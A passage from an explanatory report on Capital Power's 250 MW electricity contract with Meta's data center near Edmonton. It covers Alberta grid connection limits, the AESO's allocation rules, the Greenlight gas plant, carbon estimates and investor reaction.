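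Capital Power has been trying to get permission to use this capacity. In October 2025 it said it would keep testing a "technical solution" for running above the limit and would discuss with the AESO whether it could use up to the full capacity of both units. On Capital Power's July 29, 2026 call, a Scotiabank analyst noted that the two units had tested above 600 MW a couple of weeks earlier. Dey confirmed this and said the company was still working with the grid operator on both its own solution and alternatives.

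The tests show that the turbines can run at that level, but not that the grid could withstand the sudden loss of 600 MW. The AESO would need to be satisfied that it could before lifting the limit. Dey gave no date for a decision.

#### Why Capital Power wants to keep Genesee free

Under Phase 2 of Alberta's connection rules, large new users are expected to bring their own generation. Dey argued on the July call that Genesee's output above 466 MW per unit should count as new generation under those rules. It might also serve as bridging, or temporary supply until a customer's own plant is running. If the AESO agrees, Capital Power could offer a data center up to 400 MW from turbines it has already paid for. Pledging the units to Meta would have made this harder, which may explain why the company keeps telling investors that the Meta deal leaves Genesee free.

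Capital Power's plans for the site go far beyond 400 MW. Dey's figure of up to 2 gigawatts of data centers within four years exceeds the station's full capacity of nearly 1.9 gigawatts. Running constantly, 2 gigawatts of data centers would use about 17.5 million MWh a year. That is more than the 16.1 million MWh Capital Power's entire Alberta fleet produced in 2025, which other customers were already using. Even with the limit lifted, about 1,600 MW would have to come from new plants or other suppliers.

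Dey told Potkins that the site has about 10,000 acres suitable for development. A gas pipeline completed in 2020 can supply the whole station and, according to the annual filing, has significant room for expansion. But Capital Power would still need turbines, permits, grid connections and customers for an expansion, and it has not announced a customer for Genesee. Four years would be quick for data centers and power plants on that scale. The 2 gigawatts is better read as Dey's estimate of what the site could support than as a forecast for 2030.

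### How much carbon dioxide would the contract involve?

A gas plant's carbon dioxide emissions can be roughly estimated from how much gas it burns. The AESO's calculations use an efficient standard unit that burns 7 gigajoules of gas per MWh and an inefficient one that burns 12. The AESO puts the inefficient unit's 2025 carbon cost C$23.90 per MWh higher. At Alberta's carbon price of C$95 a tonne, that difference corresponds to about 0.25 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the extra 5 gigajoules, or about 50 kilograms per gigajoule. The efficient unit therefore emits about 0.35 tonnes per MWh and the inefficient one about 0.60.

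The next table applies these rates to the full 2.19 million MWh a year. The grid average counts cogeneration and combined-cycle plants as efficient units, steam and simple-cycle plants as inefficient ones, and everything else as emission-free.

| Source of the electricity | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh | Tonnes of CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient gas plant | 0.35 | 770,000 |
| Alberta's 2025 mix | 0.30 | 650,000 |
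| Inefficient gas plant | 0.60 | 1.3 million |

The grid figure is probably too low, because many of Alberta's cogeneration and combined-cycle plants are older than Genesee's new units and likely burn more than 7 gigajoules per MWh. Cogeneration also makes any average debatable, since the result depends on how a plant's emissions are divided between its electricity and its steam. None of the figures include methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

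The grid average may also be the wrong measure. Other Albertans will still need their electricity when Meta connects, so power plants will have to produce more than they would have without the data center. The added emissions depend on which plants respond. The plant setting the price is the one likely to respond to a small change in demand, and in 2025 that was a combined-cycle gas plant 38% of the time. The price was zero about 11% of the time, usually because wind, solar and other plants were offering more power than the province could use. Extra demand in those periods could have used electricity that would otherwise have been wasted. For most of the remaining time, the next plant in line burned gas, often less efficiently than a combined-cycle plant. The added emissions are therefore likely to be higher than an estimate based on the grid average, at least until new plants open.

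Some of the extra output could come from Genesee itself. The station produced 2.3 million MWh in the first quarter of 2026, 16% less than a year earlier, according to Capital Power's *2026 detailed facility table Q1* (2026). It was available 91% of the time, down from 96%, but that accounts for only part of the drop. It ran at about 1,070 MW on average, though the grid limit and its availability would have allowed roughly 1,270 MW.

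If efficient gas plants supplied all of Meta's 250 MW, they would emit 770,000 tonnes of carbon a year, equal to about 23% of the annual emissions Capital Power says it cut by rebuilding Genesee. Generating the rest of the data center's electricity would add to those emissions.

Alberta's carbon price gives the owner of an efficient gas plant little reason to cut its emissions further. The province charges large emitters only for emissions above a benchmark, and the AESO's efficient unit is just above it. The AESO estimates that this unit's 2025 carbon cost is C$0.42 per MWh, or less than C$1 million a year for Meta's full block. The inefficient unit's cost is C$24.32 per MWh, or about C$53 million a year. The benchmark has been getting stricter, and in 2022 the efficient unit was below it and would have earned C$0.89 per MWh.

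### The suspended federal rules

The suspension of the federal Clean Electricity Regulations in Alberta mainly affects Capital Power's next projects. In December 2025, soon after the energy accord, Dey told Bloomberg Government that companies could now build new gas plants for large data centers and that Capital Power could consider expanding Genesee.

A suspension is less secure than a repeal because a later government could bring the rules back before the Meta contract ends. Federal policy is still developing, and in May 2026 Ottawa began consultations on a National Electricity Strategy, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Canadian AI Data Center*.

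The Pembina Institute, an environmental group, objects that Alberta's side of the policy effectively forces data center developers to build gas plants instead of combining renewables with storage, Hemmadi reports. The institute also warns that consumers could pay more if the extra demand raises gas prices. Its criticism applies most directly to developers that have to bring their own generation. It partly applies to Meta's campus, since the Greenlight gas plant is being built next door, but the Capital Power contract requires no new plant.

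### Meta's clean energy pledge

Meta says it will match all of the data center's electricity use with clean energy. According to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Meta to build $9.2 billion Alberta data center, first in Canada*, it plans to do this by adding enough clean energy to Alberta's grid. Calgary.tech (2026) reports that Meta is looking for new projects in the region to contract with, and that it also matches its electricity use annually elsewhere. BetaKit's *Meta to build Canada’s largest data centre north of Edmonton* notes that Meta did not say where the renewable power would come from.

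Annual matching means that Meta pays for as much clean electricity over a year as its site uses, though not necessarily at the same times. On a calm winter night, the data center would run mostly on gas. Meta could offset that use in its accounts with electricity that a wind farm produced beyond the data center's needs on a stormy afternoon. The wind farm reduces emissions if it displaces gas power, but the data center still depends on gas plants when the wind drops.

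Meeting the pledge would require a lot of construction. A site drawing 1 gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 million MWh a year, about 61% of what all of Alberta's wind farms produced in 2025. Those farms averaged 29% of their capacity, so Meta would need about 3,400 MW of new wind capacity to match the whole site, or about 860 MW for the Capital Power block alone. Alberta connected no new wind farms in 2025. Meta doesn't need all of that capacity by 2028, because solar could cover some of the need and the site will take time to reach a full gigawatt.

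Wind farms in Alberta earn low prices because they tend to produce at the same times, which pushes the pool price down. In 2025 they received an average of C$23 per MWh, compared with an average pool price of about C$44. A long contract at a higher price, paid for by Meta, could get projects built that the market would not support. Buying credits from existing wind farms would do much less, since those farms would be running anyway.

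Capital Power has few such credits to offer. The credits from Halkirk 1 go to the California utility PG&E and those from the first phase of Whitla go to the AESO, both under 20-year contracts. Dow and the chemical company MEGlobal take the rest of Whitla's, and the telecom company TELUS takes all of Strathmore's. The federal government buys about 65% of Halkirk 2's output for its buildings in Alberta, and two other companies have most of Clydesdale's. That leaves credits for roughly 150,000 MWh a year from Halkirk 2 and Clydesdale, enough to cover about 7% of Meta's block. More should become available in 2032, when MEGlobal's contract ends, but by then Meta will have been using Alberta's electricity for about four years.

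## How much of the data center's power does the agreement cover?

Capital Power's 250 MW is about a quarter of what Meta may draw from Alberta's grid and about 14% of what the finished campus could use. The contract could supply nearly all of the electricity Meta needs when the first halls open, but that share will fall as the campus grows.

### Similar figures for the campus and the gas plant

News reports and official releases give several figures for the project that are easy to mix up. The Government of Alberta lists most of them on its figures page.

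| Figure | What it measures | Capital Power's 250 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 970 MW | The most Meta may draw from the grid | 26% |
| 1,000 MW | The size of the campus, according to Meta | 25% |
| 1,800 MW | What the finished campus could draw from the grid and on-site generation together | 14% |
| 932 MW | The capacity of Greenlight, the gas plant next door | Not applicable |

The AESO allocated the 970 MW under its interim cap on large connections, and Meta's 1 gigawatt is probably the same figure rounded up. Dey gave the largest figure, telling BNN Bloomberg that the contract would support an "up-to-1,800-megawatt data centre".

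The Government of Alberta most likely confused two of these numbers in its July 8 news release about Meta, which called Greenlight a 970 MW plant. Its July 2 statement, *Major investment in new electricity generation* (2026), gave Greenlight's output as 932 MW. The later figures page also gives 932 MW and lists the 970 MW separately as Meta's grid allocation.

Some 2025 sources give a figure of 907 MW. Pembina Pipeline, a Calgary energy company that owns almost half of Greenlight, cited it in its *PBA Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and TipRanks (2025) identifies it as the AESO's allocation to the project. Invest Alberta's *Meta makes one of the largest private-sector investments in Canadian history* refers to two phases with a combined total of about 970 MW of grid power, so the other 63 MW may belong to a separate stage of the campus.

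Greenlight's permit would let the owners double the plant's capacity to 1,864 MW. That is how much electricity the plant could generate, while Meta's similar figure of 1,800 MW is how much the campus could use.

### The share of the electricity Meta uses

A large customer seldom draws its maximum power every hour. Its load factor is its average draw as a percentage of that maximum. The province assumed a load factor of 90% when it estimated Meta's transmission fees. For a 970 MW connection, that means an average draw of 873 MW, or about 7.65 million MWh a year. A constant 250 MW would meet about 29% of this demand.

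The next table shows how the share changes with the size of the campus. It assumes that Meta's use never drops below 250 MW.

| Average draw | Electricity used in a year | Share from Capital Power |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 2.19 million MWh | 100% |
| 500 MW | 4.38 million MWh | 50% |
| 873 MW (90% of the grid allocation) | 7.65 million MWh | 29% |
| 1,620 MW (90% of full build-out) | 14.2 million MWh | 15% |

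The 90% load factor is the province's assumption, not a forecast from Meta. At 75%, the contract would cover 34% of the electricity a 970 MW campus used.

### Supplying the campus from 2028 to 2030

Capital Power expects the data center to start drawing power in the second half of 2028. Meta spokesperson Stacey Yip said in July 2026 that the center would be online in two to three years, with no exact timeline, according to BNN Bloomberg. That puts the opening between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Greenlight's owners expect their plant to start in the second half of 2030, so the data center will have to run without it for at least a year and perhaps two and a half.

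Until the power plant opens, the grid will have to supply everything the data center uses, which will increase demand by as much as 970 MW. On July 2, Sturgeon County's mayor, Alanna Hnatiw, praised Greenlight for supporting growth "without increasing demand on Alberta's electricity grid". That may be a fair description of the power plant, but it doesn't account for the data center's demand before the plant opens.

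If Meta used its whole allocation at a 90% load factor from the first day, it would need about 5.5 million MWh a year beyond the Capital Power contract. Buying that electricity from the pool at the average 2025 price of about C$44 per MWh would cost roughly C$240 million a year. Meta would also be exposed to price spikes. At the current price cap of C$1,000 per MWh, the 623 MWh left uncovered in an average hour would cost C$623,000. Purchases on that scale could push up the pool price for everyone else.

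Meta could avoid some of this risk by signing contracts with other producers. BNN Bloomberg reported that Meta has the right to connect before Greenlight starts and may sign with other suppliers if needed. Capital Power's memorandum did not name Meta at first, and a deal with another supplier might not either.

The gap will also be smaller if the campus fills up slowly, which is likely because construction will continue through 2029. If Meta's average draw rose steadily from zero to 873 MW over two years, it would pass Capital Power's 250 MW after about seven months. Over the two years, the campus would use 7.65 million MWh, and the agreement would cover about 49% of it. Meta would have about 630,000 MWh to spare in the first seven months and would need about 3.9 million MWh from elsewhere after that.

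Meta has not published a schedule for filling the site, so the true figure could be well above or below 49%. But a data center does not reach full use on the day it opens, so the 29% figure probably understates Capital Power's share of Meta's early supply.

### Greenlight

Greenlight is a 932 MW combined-cycle gas plant that will supply only Meta's data center. Pembina Pipeline and Morgan Stanley Infrastructure Partners, an investment fund manager, each own 47.5% of it. Kineticor, an Alberta power plant developer that originated the project, owns the other 5%. On July 2, Pembina (2026) announced the decision to build the plant but did not name the customer. On the day of the groundbreaking, it confirmed that the customer was Meta.

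The plant will be "behind the meter", meaning its electricity will go to the data center without passing through the public grid, so the campus could eventually use far more than its 970 MW grid allocation.

The total cost is about C$4.6 billion, made up of C$4.0 billion for the plant and C$0.6 billion for interest and other financing costs during construction. Fixed-price agreements cover about 85% of the construction cost. Siemens Energy is supplying the turbines, and a consortium of Aecon and Técnicas Reunidas is designing and building the plant. The owners are borrowing about 60% of the money. Pembina is also receiving C$190 million as its share of the proceeds from selling land to Meta.

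At full output, Greenlight will burn about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day. That is about 7 gigajoules per MWh, the same rate as the AESO's efficient standard unit. If it ran at full output all year, it would emit about 2.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to about 85% of the annual reduction Capital Power attributes to rebuilding Genesee. Pembina mentions storing the emissions underground as a future opportunity but has not included it in the project.

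CP24 (2026) reported that the Pembina Institute, which is unrelated to the pipeline company, called Greenlight a missed opportunity to use cheaper renewables while the cost of gas-fired power is soaring.

#### What Meta will pay for Greenlight's power

Meta's contract with Greenlight is a tolling agreement for all 932 MW. Meta makes a capacity payment and usage payments that cover fuel, operations and maintenance, so it bears the risk of higher gas prices. If the plant ran at full output, each C$1 per gigajoule increase in the gas price would cost Meta about C$58 million a year.

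Pembina has not disclosed the capacity payment, but its forecasts allow a rough estimate. It expects its share of Greenlight to add about C$310 million a year to adjusted EBITDA, which implies C$620 million to C$650 million for the whole plant. Most of that should come from capacity payments, because usage payments mainly cover costs. The capacity payments would then be about C$55,000 to C$58,000 per megawatt per month, nearly three times the C$20,000 in the earlier hypothetical example.

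That is C$76 to C$80 per MWh if the plant runs at full output all year. Gas at C$2 per gigajoule would add about C$14, bringing the total to at least C$90, roughly twice the average pool price in 2025. Meta would pay more per MWh if it used the plant less.

This estimate shows that Meta was willing to pay well above recent market prices for a dedicated supply, which would have helped Capital Power argue for a higher price. It is not a measure of what Meta pays Capital Power, whose plants already exist and do not have to earn back C$4.9 million per megawatt of new spending.

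### After Greenlight opens

The Capital Power contract will overlap with Greenlight for at least about eight years. How useful the contract is to Meta in those years depends on how quickly the campus grows.

If the campus still draws no more than 970 MW when Greenlight opens, Meta will have more power under contract than it needs. Greenlight and Capital Power together would provide 1,182 MW for a site using 873 MW on average. Meta could run Greenlight less and save on gas, though it would still owe the capacity payments. It could also sell energy from the Capital Power block, if the contract allows it. The block would be useful mainly as a backup, such as when one of Greenlight's two units is down for maintenance.

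At full build-out, Meta would need Capital Power's 250 MW block all the time. The campus would draw 1,800 MW and Greenlight would produce 932 MW, so the grid would have to supply the remaining 868 MW. The block would cover about 29% of that, leaving 618 MW to come from the pool or other suppliers.

A sudden failure at Greenlight would be harder to manage at that stage. Each of its units will produce about 466 MW, which is also the largest sudden loss that Alberta's grid can normally absorb. The match may well be deliberate, since the data center would immediately try to draw the missing power from the grid. But if the campus were drawing 868 MW from the grid when one unit failed, its grid demand would rise to 1,334 MW, or 364 MW above its present allocation. Meta would have to cut its use, switch to backup equipment or obtain a larger grid connection, because more contracts like Capital Power's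 would not raise the allocation.

### Construction so far

Clark Builders and PCL Construction began work on the data center as a joint venture in July 2026, according to Quirke (2026), in *Meta to build C$13bn data centre in Canada*. Construction was well underway by September 17, according to Weisberg (2026), in *Construction progress at Meta AI data centre*, for CTV News. The first halls were still about two years away, so this progress is weak evidence that they will open on time.

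Greenlight was also under construction by November 11, according to *Another giant data centre is in the works for northern Alberta* (Potkins, 2026). A year earlier, in an early federal review, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada had found that other measures would limit or address any harmful effects of the plant within federal jurisdiction (*Greenlight Electricity Centre Project*, 2025). Pembina said in July 2026 that the project had all its major regulatory approvals.

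Greenlight's gas supply depends partly on a proposed expansion of Pembina's Alliance pipeline, which would open in late 2029. Greenlight has reserved space on the expansion and on TC Energy's existing pipeline system. Pembina had not made a final decision on the expansion when Greenlight's owners committed to the power plant. Having two routes reduces the risk, but a delay to the expansion could still leave the plant with less flexibility in its first year.

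On its July results call, Pembina (2026) said it was talking to customers about building a second phase and had bought more land around the site. Chris Scherman, an executive on the call, would not give a date but pointed to the AESO's Phase 2 process as a guide to the timing. In November, chief executive Scott Burrows said the company was "feeling confident about future development phases", Potkins reported.

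Potkins also found filings for a separate data center called Lynx, which would need up to 3,600 MW, and for a gas plant that could supply it. A company linked to Pembina had bought 134 acres in the same area in October. Lynx is still a proposal, and its demand, up to twice that of Meta's finished campus, is not part of Meta's 1,800 MW.

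## How did Alberta's grid operator respond, and what are its rules?

The AESO does not appear to have commented publicly on Capital Power's contract with Meta in July 2026 or since. Its decision concerned only the Sturgeon County site's grid connection, and it made that decision before the companies announced their deal. The AESO's *Large Load Projects* page lists the site as "GLDC Load", with a signed connection contract for 970 MW, and does not mention Meta or Capital Power.

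The AESO did comment that month on how new data centers would affect prices, but it was answering questions about a different plan, under which other data centers could share 1,600 MW of temporary grid power while their own power plants are being built. In written answers published by Macpherson (2026) in *Temporary Grid Power for Data Centres Will Raise Electricity Bills*, the AESO predicted that the extra demand would "increase pool prices while reducing transmission costs" and attract new generation. Chris Connoly, who manages large connections at the AESO, had told an industry session in June that existing plants would have to run more, which would push prices up. The same reasoning should apply to Meta, since its data center will open before Greenlight does, but the AESO's answers did not cover Meta's project.

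### Why the AESO capped new connections at 1,200 MW

Very large new customers used to be rare in Alberta. Over five years, the AESO handled 22 projects to connect new load (electricity demand), totaling 1,200 MW, according to its *Interim Connection Limit and Assignment* (2025), a presentation to industry. Companies were asking to connect far more generation than load, so the AESO could study each project separately and assume there would be enough electricity for it. Then 44 projects requested 17,000 MW within 16 months. By June 2025, data centers alone had requested 16,229 MW, and most had no new generation that would be ready in time.

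On June 4, 2025, the AESO (2025) announced an interim limit of 1,200 MW on the large new loads it would connect through 2028. By comparison, the city of Edmonton uses about 1,400 MW. "Alberta has never seen this level and volume of load connection ..." chief executive Aaron Engen said that day.

The AESO arrived at 1,200 MW by estimating how much electricity would be left over at the peak of the winter of 2027–28.

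| Step | MW |
|---|---|
| Supply the AESO expects to be able to call on | 16,700 |
| Minus plants that are broken down, under maintenance or running below capacity | 2,000 |
| Minus reserves for sudden failures | 750 |
| Minus forecast peak demand, without the new large loads | 12,750 |
| Left for large new loads | 1,200 |

The first line includes gas, hydro, biomass and storage, along with new plants that the AESO considered certain enough. It also includes imports from British Columbia and Montana, but none over the McNeill link to Saskatchewan, which the AESO considered unreliable. It excludes wind and solar. Alberta's demand peaks on winter evenings, after dark, and the province's wind farms have historically produced little or nothing in extreme cold.

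Alberta's installed capacity is a poor guide to what the grid can support. Capacity was 23,393 MW in July 2026, more than 10,000 MW above the record demand of 12,785 MW, but about 7,500 MW of it is wind and solar. The AESO estimated in its study that 13,950 MW, including imports, would be available for a winter peak after outages and reserves, or about 60% of installed capacity.

The AESO called its scenario conservative, but it was not a worst case because it assumed that outages would be average and that mothballed plants would return to service. The AESO wanted enough margin to avoid emergency steps such as asking the public to use less electricity, as it did in January 2024.

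Demand has since grown faster than the study allowed for. The record demand on December 11, 2025 was 35 MW above the peak the AESO had forecast for two winters later, even though the forecast included a safety margin. Using the record in the calculation would lower the limit from 1,200 MW to 1,165 MW. Two more winters of growth could reduce it further unless new plants open or imports increase. The AESO said in 2025 that the limit could change with its assumptions, and left the decision on how often to recalculate it to Phase 2, the longer-term rules. It expected to have signed contracts for the full 1,200 MW by then.

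The Capital Power contract does not change this calculation because the study already counted Alberta's existing gas plants, including Capital Power's, and the contract adds no new ones. The province will have the same amount of electricity available on a cold January evening whether Meta buys from Capital Power or from the pool.

### How the AESO shared out the 1,200 MW

The AESO opened the process only to developers who wanted power in 2027 or 2028 for projects of at least 75 MW. The projects also had to have reached the study stage and need no upgrades to the wider transmission network. By the end of June 2025, each developer had to show support from the local municipality and post financial security of about C$14 million per 100 MW. At that rate, the developer of a 970 MW project would post about C$136 million.

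The AESO then divided the limit in proportion to the developers' qualified requests. In September 2025, the AESO (2025) reported that five developers had qualified, with 15 projects totaling 4,800 MW. The 1,200 MW limit was a quarter of that total, so a developer that had qualified with 1,000 MW would have received an initial offer of about 250 MW. If a developer declined, the AESO would divide its share among the rest. Developers could concentrate their megawatts in one project and, at their own request, trade them with each other before the final allocation.

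After trading and withdrawals, two developers held the entire 1,200 MW limit. Pembina and Kineticor, the partners behind Greenlight, ended up with 970 MW, and TransAlta has the other 230 MW for its Keephills project, 70 kilometers west of Edmonton. Under the initial formula, a developer would have needed 3,880 MW of qualified requests to receive 970 MW. Pembina and Kineticor's proposed power plant was less than half of 3,880 MW, so they probably got much of their allocation from developers that dropped out or traded.

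Little is publicly known about the price of the traded megawatts. Reynar (2026), in *Alberta's AI Data Centre Power Gold Rush*, reports that Kalina, another developer, sold its allocation for C$18 million. That figure comes from a consultant's blog, which is weaker evidence than a company filing.

The final division also helps explain why early reports gave Greenlight's share as 907 MW. In September 2025, three projects still shared the 1,200 MW. Subtracting Greenlight's 907 MW and Keephills' 230 MW leaves 63 MW, which is also the difference between Greenlight's early share and its final 970 MW. The third project probably held those 63 MW before the Greenlight partners combined it with Greenlight.

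#### From Greenlight to Meta

The Logic reported in 2025 that the Greenlight partners obtained the allocation for a customer they did not name. According to Mondaq, a developer can transfer a Phase 1 connection contract to another company but not to another location. Meta bought land from the Greenlight partners and is building there, so it could take over the allocation without applying for a new one. The Government of Alberta now describes the 970 MW as Meta's, although the AESO's page still uses the project's original name.

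The restriction on location made the site valuable because a technology company that wanted a large grid connection in Alberta before 2029 could get one only at Greenlight or Keephills.

### Objections to the allocation

Capital Power received no share for the 1,500 MW of data centers it wanted to connect at Genesee, and it disputed the allocation. If all 1,500 MW had been part of the 4,800 MW that qualified, the formula would have produced an initial offer of 375 MW, which may be too little for a company planning a gigawatt campus.

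The Business Council of Canada, which represents large companies, made a similar argument on the day of the announcement. It welcomed the clarity but thought that spreading 1,200 MW over up to 15 projects conflicted with Alberta's aim of attracting the biggest technology companies.

The AESO believed the law required it to give every customer a reasonable opportunity to connect and to support fair and open competition. A proportional split met both requirements and was simple enough to complete in a few months. It also meant the AESO did not have to judge which developer had the best project.

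A single campus holds 81% of the limit, so the outcome the Business Council feared did not occur. The campus got that share because developers could trade or withdraw, not because the formula favored large projects, so private deals helped decide who received most of a scarce public resource. The AESO could have ranked the projects by readiness or by how much new generation they would bring, and its later rules do both.

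Capital Power has still gained from the allocation through its contract with Meta. It was also one of nine companies, including TransAlta and Kineticor, that advised the AESO on the next set of rules, according to the AESO's *Phase 2A* (2026).

### The projects still waiting

The 1,200 MW limit has not discouraged new applications. Data center requests passed 20,000 MW in September 2025 and stood at about 19,565 MW on July 30, 2026. *Data Centre West 2026*, a conference report by two Bennett Jones lawyers, puts them above 20,600 MW by September 2026 (Lees and Kennedy, 2026). That is about 1.6 times Alberta's record hourly electricity use.

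Developers are unlikely to build all of this. In the first round, only about 30% of the capacity requested met the AESO's conditions in time, though some of the rest was at too early a stage to take part. Asking for a connection also costs far less than building a data center, and a company can apply at several sites and build at one, so the total is a better measure of interest in Alberta than of future demand.

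The first projects also affect other industries that need power. The AESO told Macpherson that temporary power for data centers would not slow down other large customers. At the June session, however, Connoly told a representative of industrial consumers that new large loads would probably proceed more slowly than in the past until the grid had more capacity. Connoly's answer fits the AESO's study better, which allowed for no large loads beyond the 1,200 MW.

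### Phase 2: bring your own generation

Under Phase 2, a large data center gets priority if it arranges for enough new generation to match its demand. Alberta's government put this policy into law in the Data Centre Regulation on June 9, 2026, and the AESO published detailed draft rules later that month. The AESO (2026) aimed to start in August, but in September it postponed the start until later in the fall, Lees and Kennedy reported. On October 6, *Power proposal for data centres limited to natural gas* (Weisberg, 2026) still described the rules as a proposal. The final rules may therefore differ from the June draft.

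The Government of Alberta's *Is Alberta's grid ready?* says that the AESO is independent and that no minister can order it to connect a project. That is true of individual projects, but the government decided which kinds of project go first. The regulation also removed a check on the AESO by ending the requirement that the Alberta Utilities Commission consider whether rules made under the regulation support fair and open competition.

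Kennedy, Ignasiak and colleagues (2026), in *Alberta's BYOG Framework*, explain the regulation and the draft rules. A project would go through these steps:

1. The developer applies during a six-week window, which the AESO plans to open about every nine months. The rules cover data centers that would draw 75 MW or more directly from the transmission network.
2. The developer links, or "tethers", the data center to one or more generation projects. These can be anywhere on the grid, but together they must be able to supply at least as much power as the data center's maximum demand.
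3. The AESO scores the project's readiness, including the developer's credit rating and experience, and whether it has ordered equipment and secured a gas supply. The developer also pays C$15,000 per MW, which it gets back when it signs a connection contract.
4. The AESO studies the effect on the grid for three to six months and then offers a contract.
5. The data center connects once its generation has received access to the grid, unless it qualifies for temporary power.

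Splitting up a project will not necessarily avoid these rules. The AESO had noticed more applications just below 75 MW, and the regulation lets it treat neighboring or jointly owned facilities as one data center.

#### What counts as new generation

Under the regulation, new power plants and storage qualify, as do expansions of existing plants. An existing plant also qualifies if the AESO has declared it "underutilized", meaning that it has capacity the grid isn't using. The last category could help Capital Power, which wants credit for output that Genesee can't deliver because of a grid limit.

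If another company signed the same 250 MW agreement as Meta today, it would have a supplier but no claim to priority for a grid connection, because an ordinary contract with an existing plant does not qualify. Meta could rely on existing plants because its site already had an allocation.

The AESO's June draft is narrower than the regulation and accepts only gas-fired plants. The Logic reported that a plant must pass what the AESO calls an "electrical island" test, meaning it could keep the data center running even if both were cut off from the rest of the grid. Wind and solar farms fail this test because they could not power the data center on a calm night. The AESO plans to review the restriction before each application window.

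The Pembina Institute (2026) wants the AESO to judge the performance of a whole portfolio, which could combine several kinds of generation with a promise to use less power when supply is short. The gas-only rule excludes even combinations that could provide the firm winter supply the AESO rightly says the grid needs, such as a wind farm with enough storage or backup generation. The regulation allows storage but gives the AESO broad discretion over tethering, so the narrower rule is within the AESO's powers.

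#### Temporary power from the grid

Bridging gives a data center grid power while its own power plant is being built, which should take about four years in Greenlight's case. The Alberta Utilities Commission must first approve the plant, and each bridging contract can last no more than three years. The data center's access to grid power grows as the plant reaches construction milestones.

A data center whose plant takes four years to build could start using bridging power one year after construction begins. If the plant were then a year late, the bridging contract would expire and the data center would lose that power before the plant was ready. This gives developers a strong reason to order turbines early and build on time.

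The proposed total of 1,600 MW would come on top of the first 1,200 MW, which was all the grid had room for. The AESO says the grid can support the combined 2,800 MW because the operator can cut off bridged load whenever reliability is at risk. It sized the first limit for customers it had committed to serve even at the winter peak. Demand is lower for most of the year, so the grid has electricity to spare for customers that accept interruptions.

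#### Data centers on local networks

Developers could also avoid the rules by connecting to a local distribution network instead of the transmission system. On December 2, 2026, the AESO announced plans to close this gap, according to Calgary Dispatch's *AESO plans new power rules for data centres on Alberta’s local grids* (2026). Qualifying data centers on local networks would also have to arrange new generation equal to their demand, and operate for at least a year before requesting a transmission connection.

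The AESO intends to submit these rules to the commission in January 2027. It has not decided how they would apply to projects already under development.

### Which customers lose power first

The regulation sets an order for cutting demand when electricity runs short:

1. Data centers on bridging power must reduce their use before any other customer.
2. If that is not enough, all other large data centers must follow, even if their own generation is running.
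3. Only then do other customers lose power. The province says its emergency procedures protect homes and essential services the longest.

A data center that aims to be available 99.999% of the time can lose power for only about five minutes a year. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that developers who want this level of reliability will probably need backup power.

A supply contract does not move a customer down this list. If the AESO ordered Meta to cut its use, Meta would have to comply even if all of Capital Power's plants were running. If the companies use a contract for differences, Capital Power would owe Meta money when the pool price was high, even if the data center was using no power.

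### Which rules apply to Meta

Meta's 970 MW falls under Phase 1, so Meta does not have to tether its data center to new generation or apply for bridging. It can use grid power before Greenlight opens without the three-year limit, and it will not be among the first to lose power. Later projects of the same size will have none of these advantages. The province says the campus and Greenlight are using a separate 2024 law that lets a company generate its own power and sell the surplus to the grid.

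Phase 2 would apply if Meta wanted more than 970 MW from the grid, for example to cover an outage at Greenlight once the campus is complete.

The emergency rules probably apply to Meta. The regulation covers every data center that can draw at least 75 MW from the transmission system, and Kennedy and colleagues mention no exception for Phase 1 projects. Meta would therefore have to cut its power use after any bridged data centers but before homes and other businesses. There may be few or no bridged data centers in late 2028, so Meta could be among the first customers to lose power in a shortage.

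The site also has to meet technical requirements that the AESO was still writing when it allocated the 1,200 MW. *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres* (Safari, Hajian and colleagues, June 2026) describes these requirements, which cover how quickly a data center may raise or lower its demand, how it reconnects after an interruption and whether it can stay connected through a brief disturbance on the grid. Macpherson reports, citing the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, that a group of computers training an AI model can cut its demand by hundreds of megawatts in an instant. Supply then suddenly exceeds demand, which can disturb the grid as much as the loss of a large power plant.

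Signing the connection contract was only one step in the AESO's procedure, which also requires detailed plans for the connection, approval from the Alberta Utilities Commission and construction of the facilities. A customer that cancels, delays or reduces its contract without giving five years' notice has to pay the AESO. The security of roughly C$136 million for a 970 MW project covers that payment in full, plus two months of transmission charges. It gives Meta a reason to keep to its schedule, which also helps Capital Power, but it is only about 1% of what Meta plans to spend on the data center.

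## How did investors and analysts respond?

Investors had known the outline of the Meta contract for seven months before Capital Power announced it, and the share price had already risen. The shares closed at C$74.40 in Toronto on July 8, 2026, valuing the company at C$11.7 billion. Capital Power (2026) published the news at 8:53 p.m. Eastern time, after trading ended. On December 2, the day before the takeover announcement, the shares closed at C$68.97, 7% lower than on July 8.

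### Share prices from the memorandum to the takeover

| Date | Share price | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | C$63.20 during trading | Day of the memorandum with an unnamed developer |
| March 6, 2026 | C$60.77 | Two days after the annual results |
| May 2026 | About C$63.90 | Before Alberta's data center regulation |
| July 8, 2026 | C$74.40 | Hours before the contract announcement |
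| 30 days to December 2, 2026 | About C$64 on average | Around and after the third-quarter results |
| December 2, 2026 | C$68.97 | Last close before the takeover announcement |
| December 3, 2026 | C$85.00 offered | Takeover agreement |

BNN Bloomberg reported that the C$85 offer was 33% above the 30-day average share price, which puts that average at about C$64. This was almost the same as the price in May, before Meta's name was public. By the autumn, other influences had outweighed whatever value investors placed on the contract.

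Capital Power's shares rose most before the announcement, gaining 16% between May and July 8. During those weeks Alberta put its data center policy into law and Greenlight's owners committed to building their plant, so investors had new reasons to expect large customers in the province. A general rise in power company shares could also explain part of the gain. TransAlta would be the best comparison, because it also owns Alberta gas plants and has a data center memorandum.

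Investors' reaction to the December memorandum is unclear. RTTNews' *Capital Power Unveils 2030 Growth Plan, Signs Major MOUs At Investor Day* put the shares at C$63.20 that day, "up" C$2.33 or 3.56%. But a rise of C$2.33 to that price would be 3.8%, while a fall of C$2.33 would be 3.56%, so the shares had probably fallen. Capital Power also announced new growth targets and a US$3 billion partnership with Apollo that day, and investors may have been responding to those.

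### Why shareholders might like the contract

The contract gives Capital Power steadier income from plants it already owns. On the company's July 29 call, chief financial officer Kevin MacIntosh said it had invested more than C$12 billion since 2016 to grow from about 3 gigawatts to more than 12. The Meta contract doesn't require the borrowing or share issues that such growth does.

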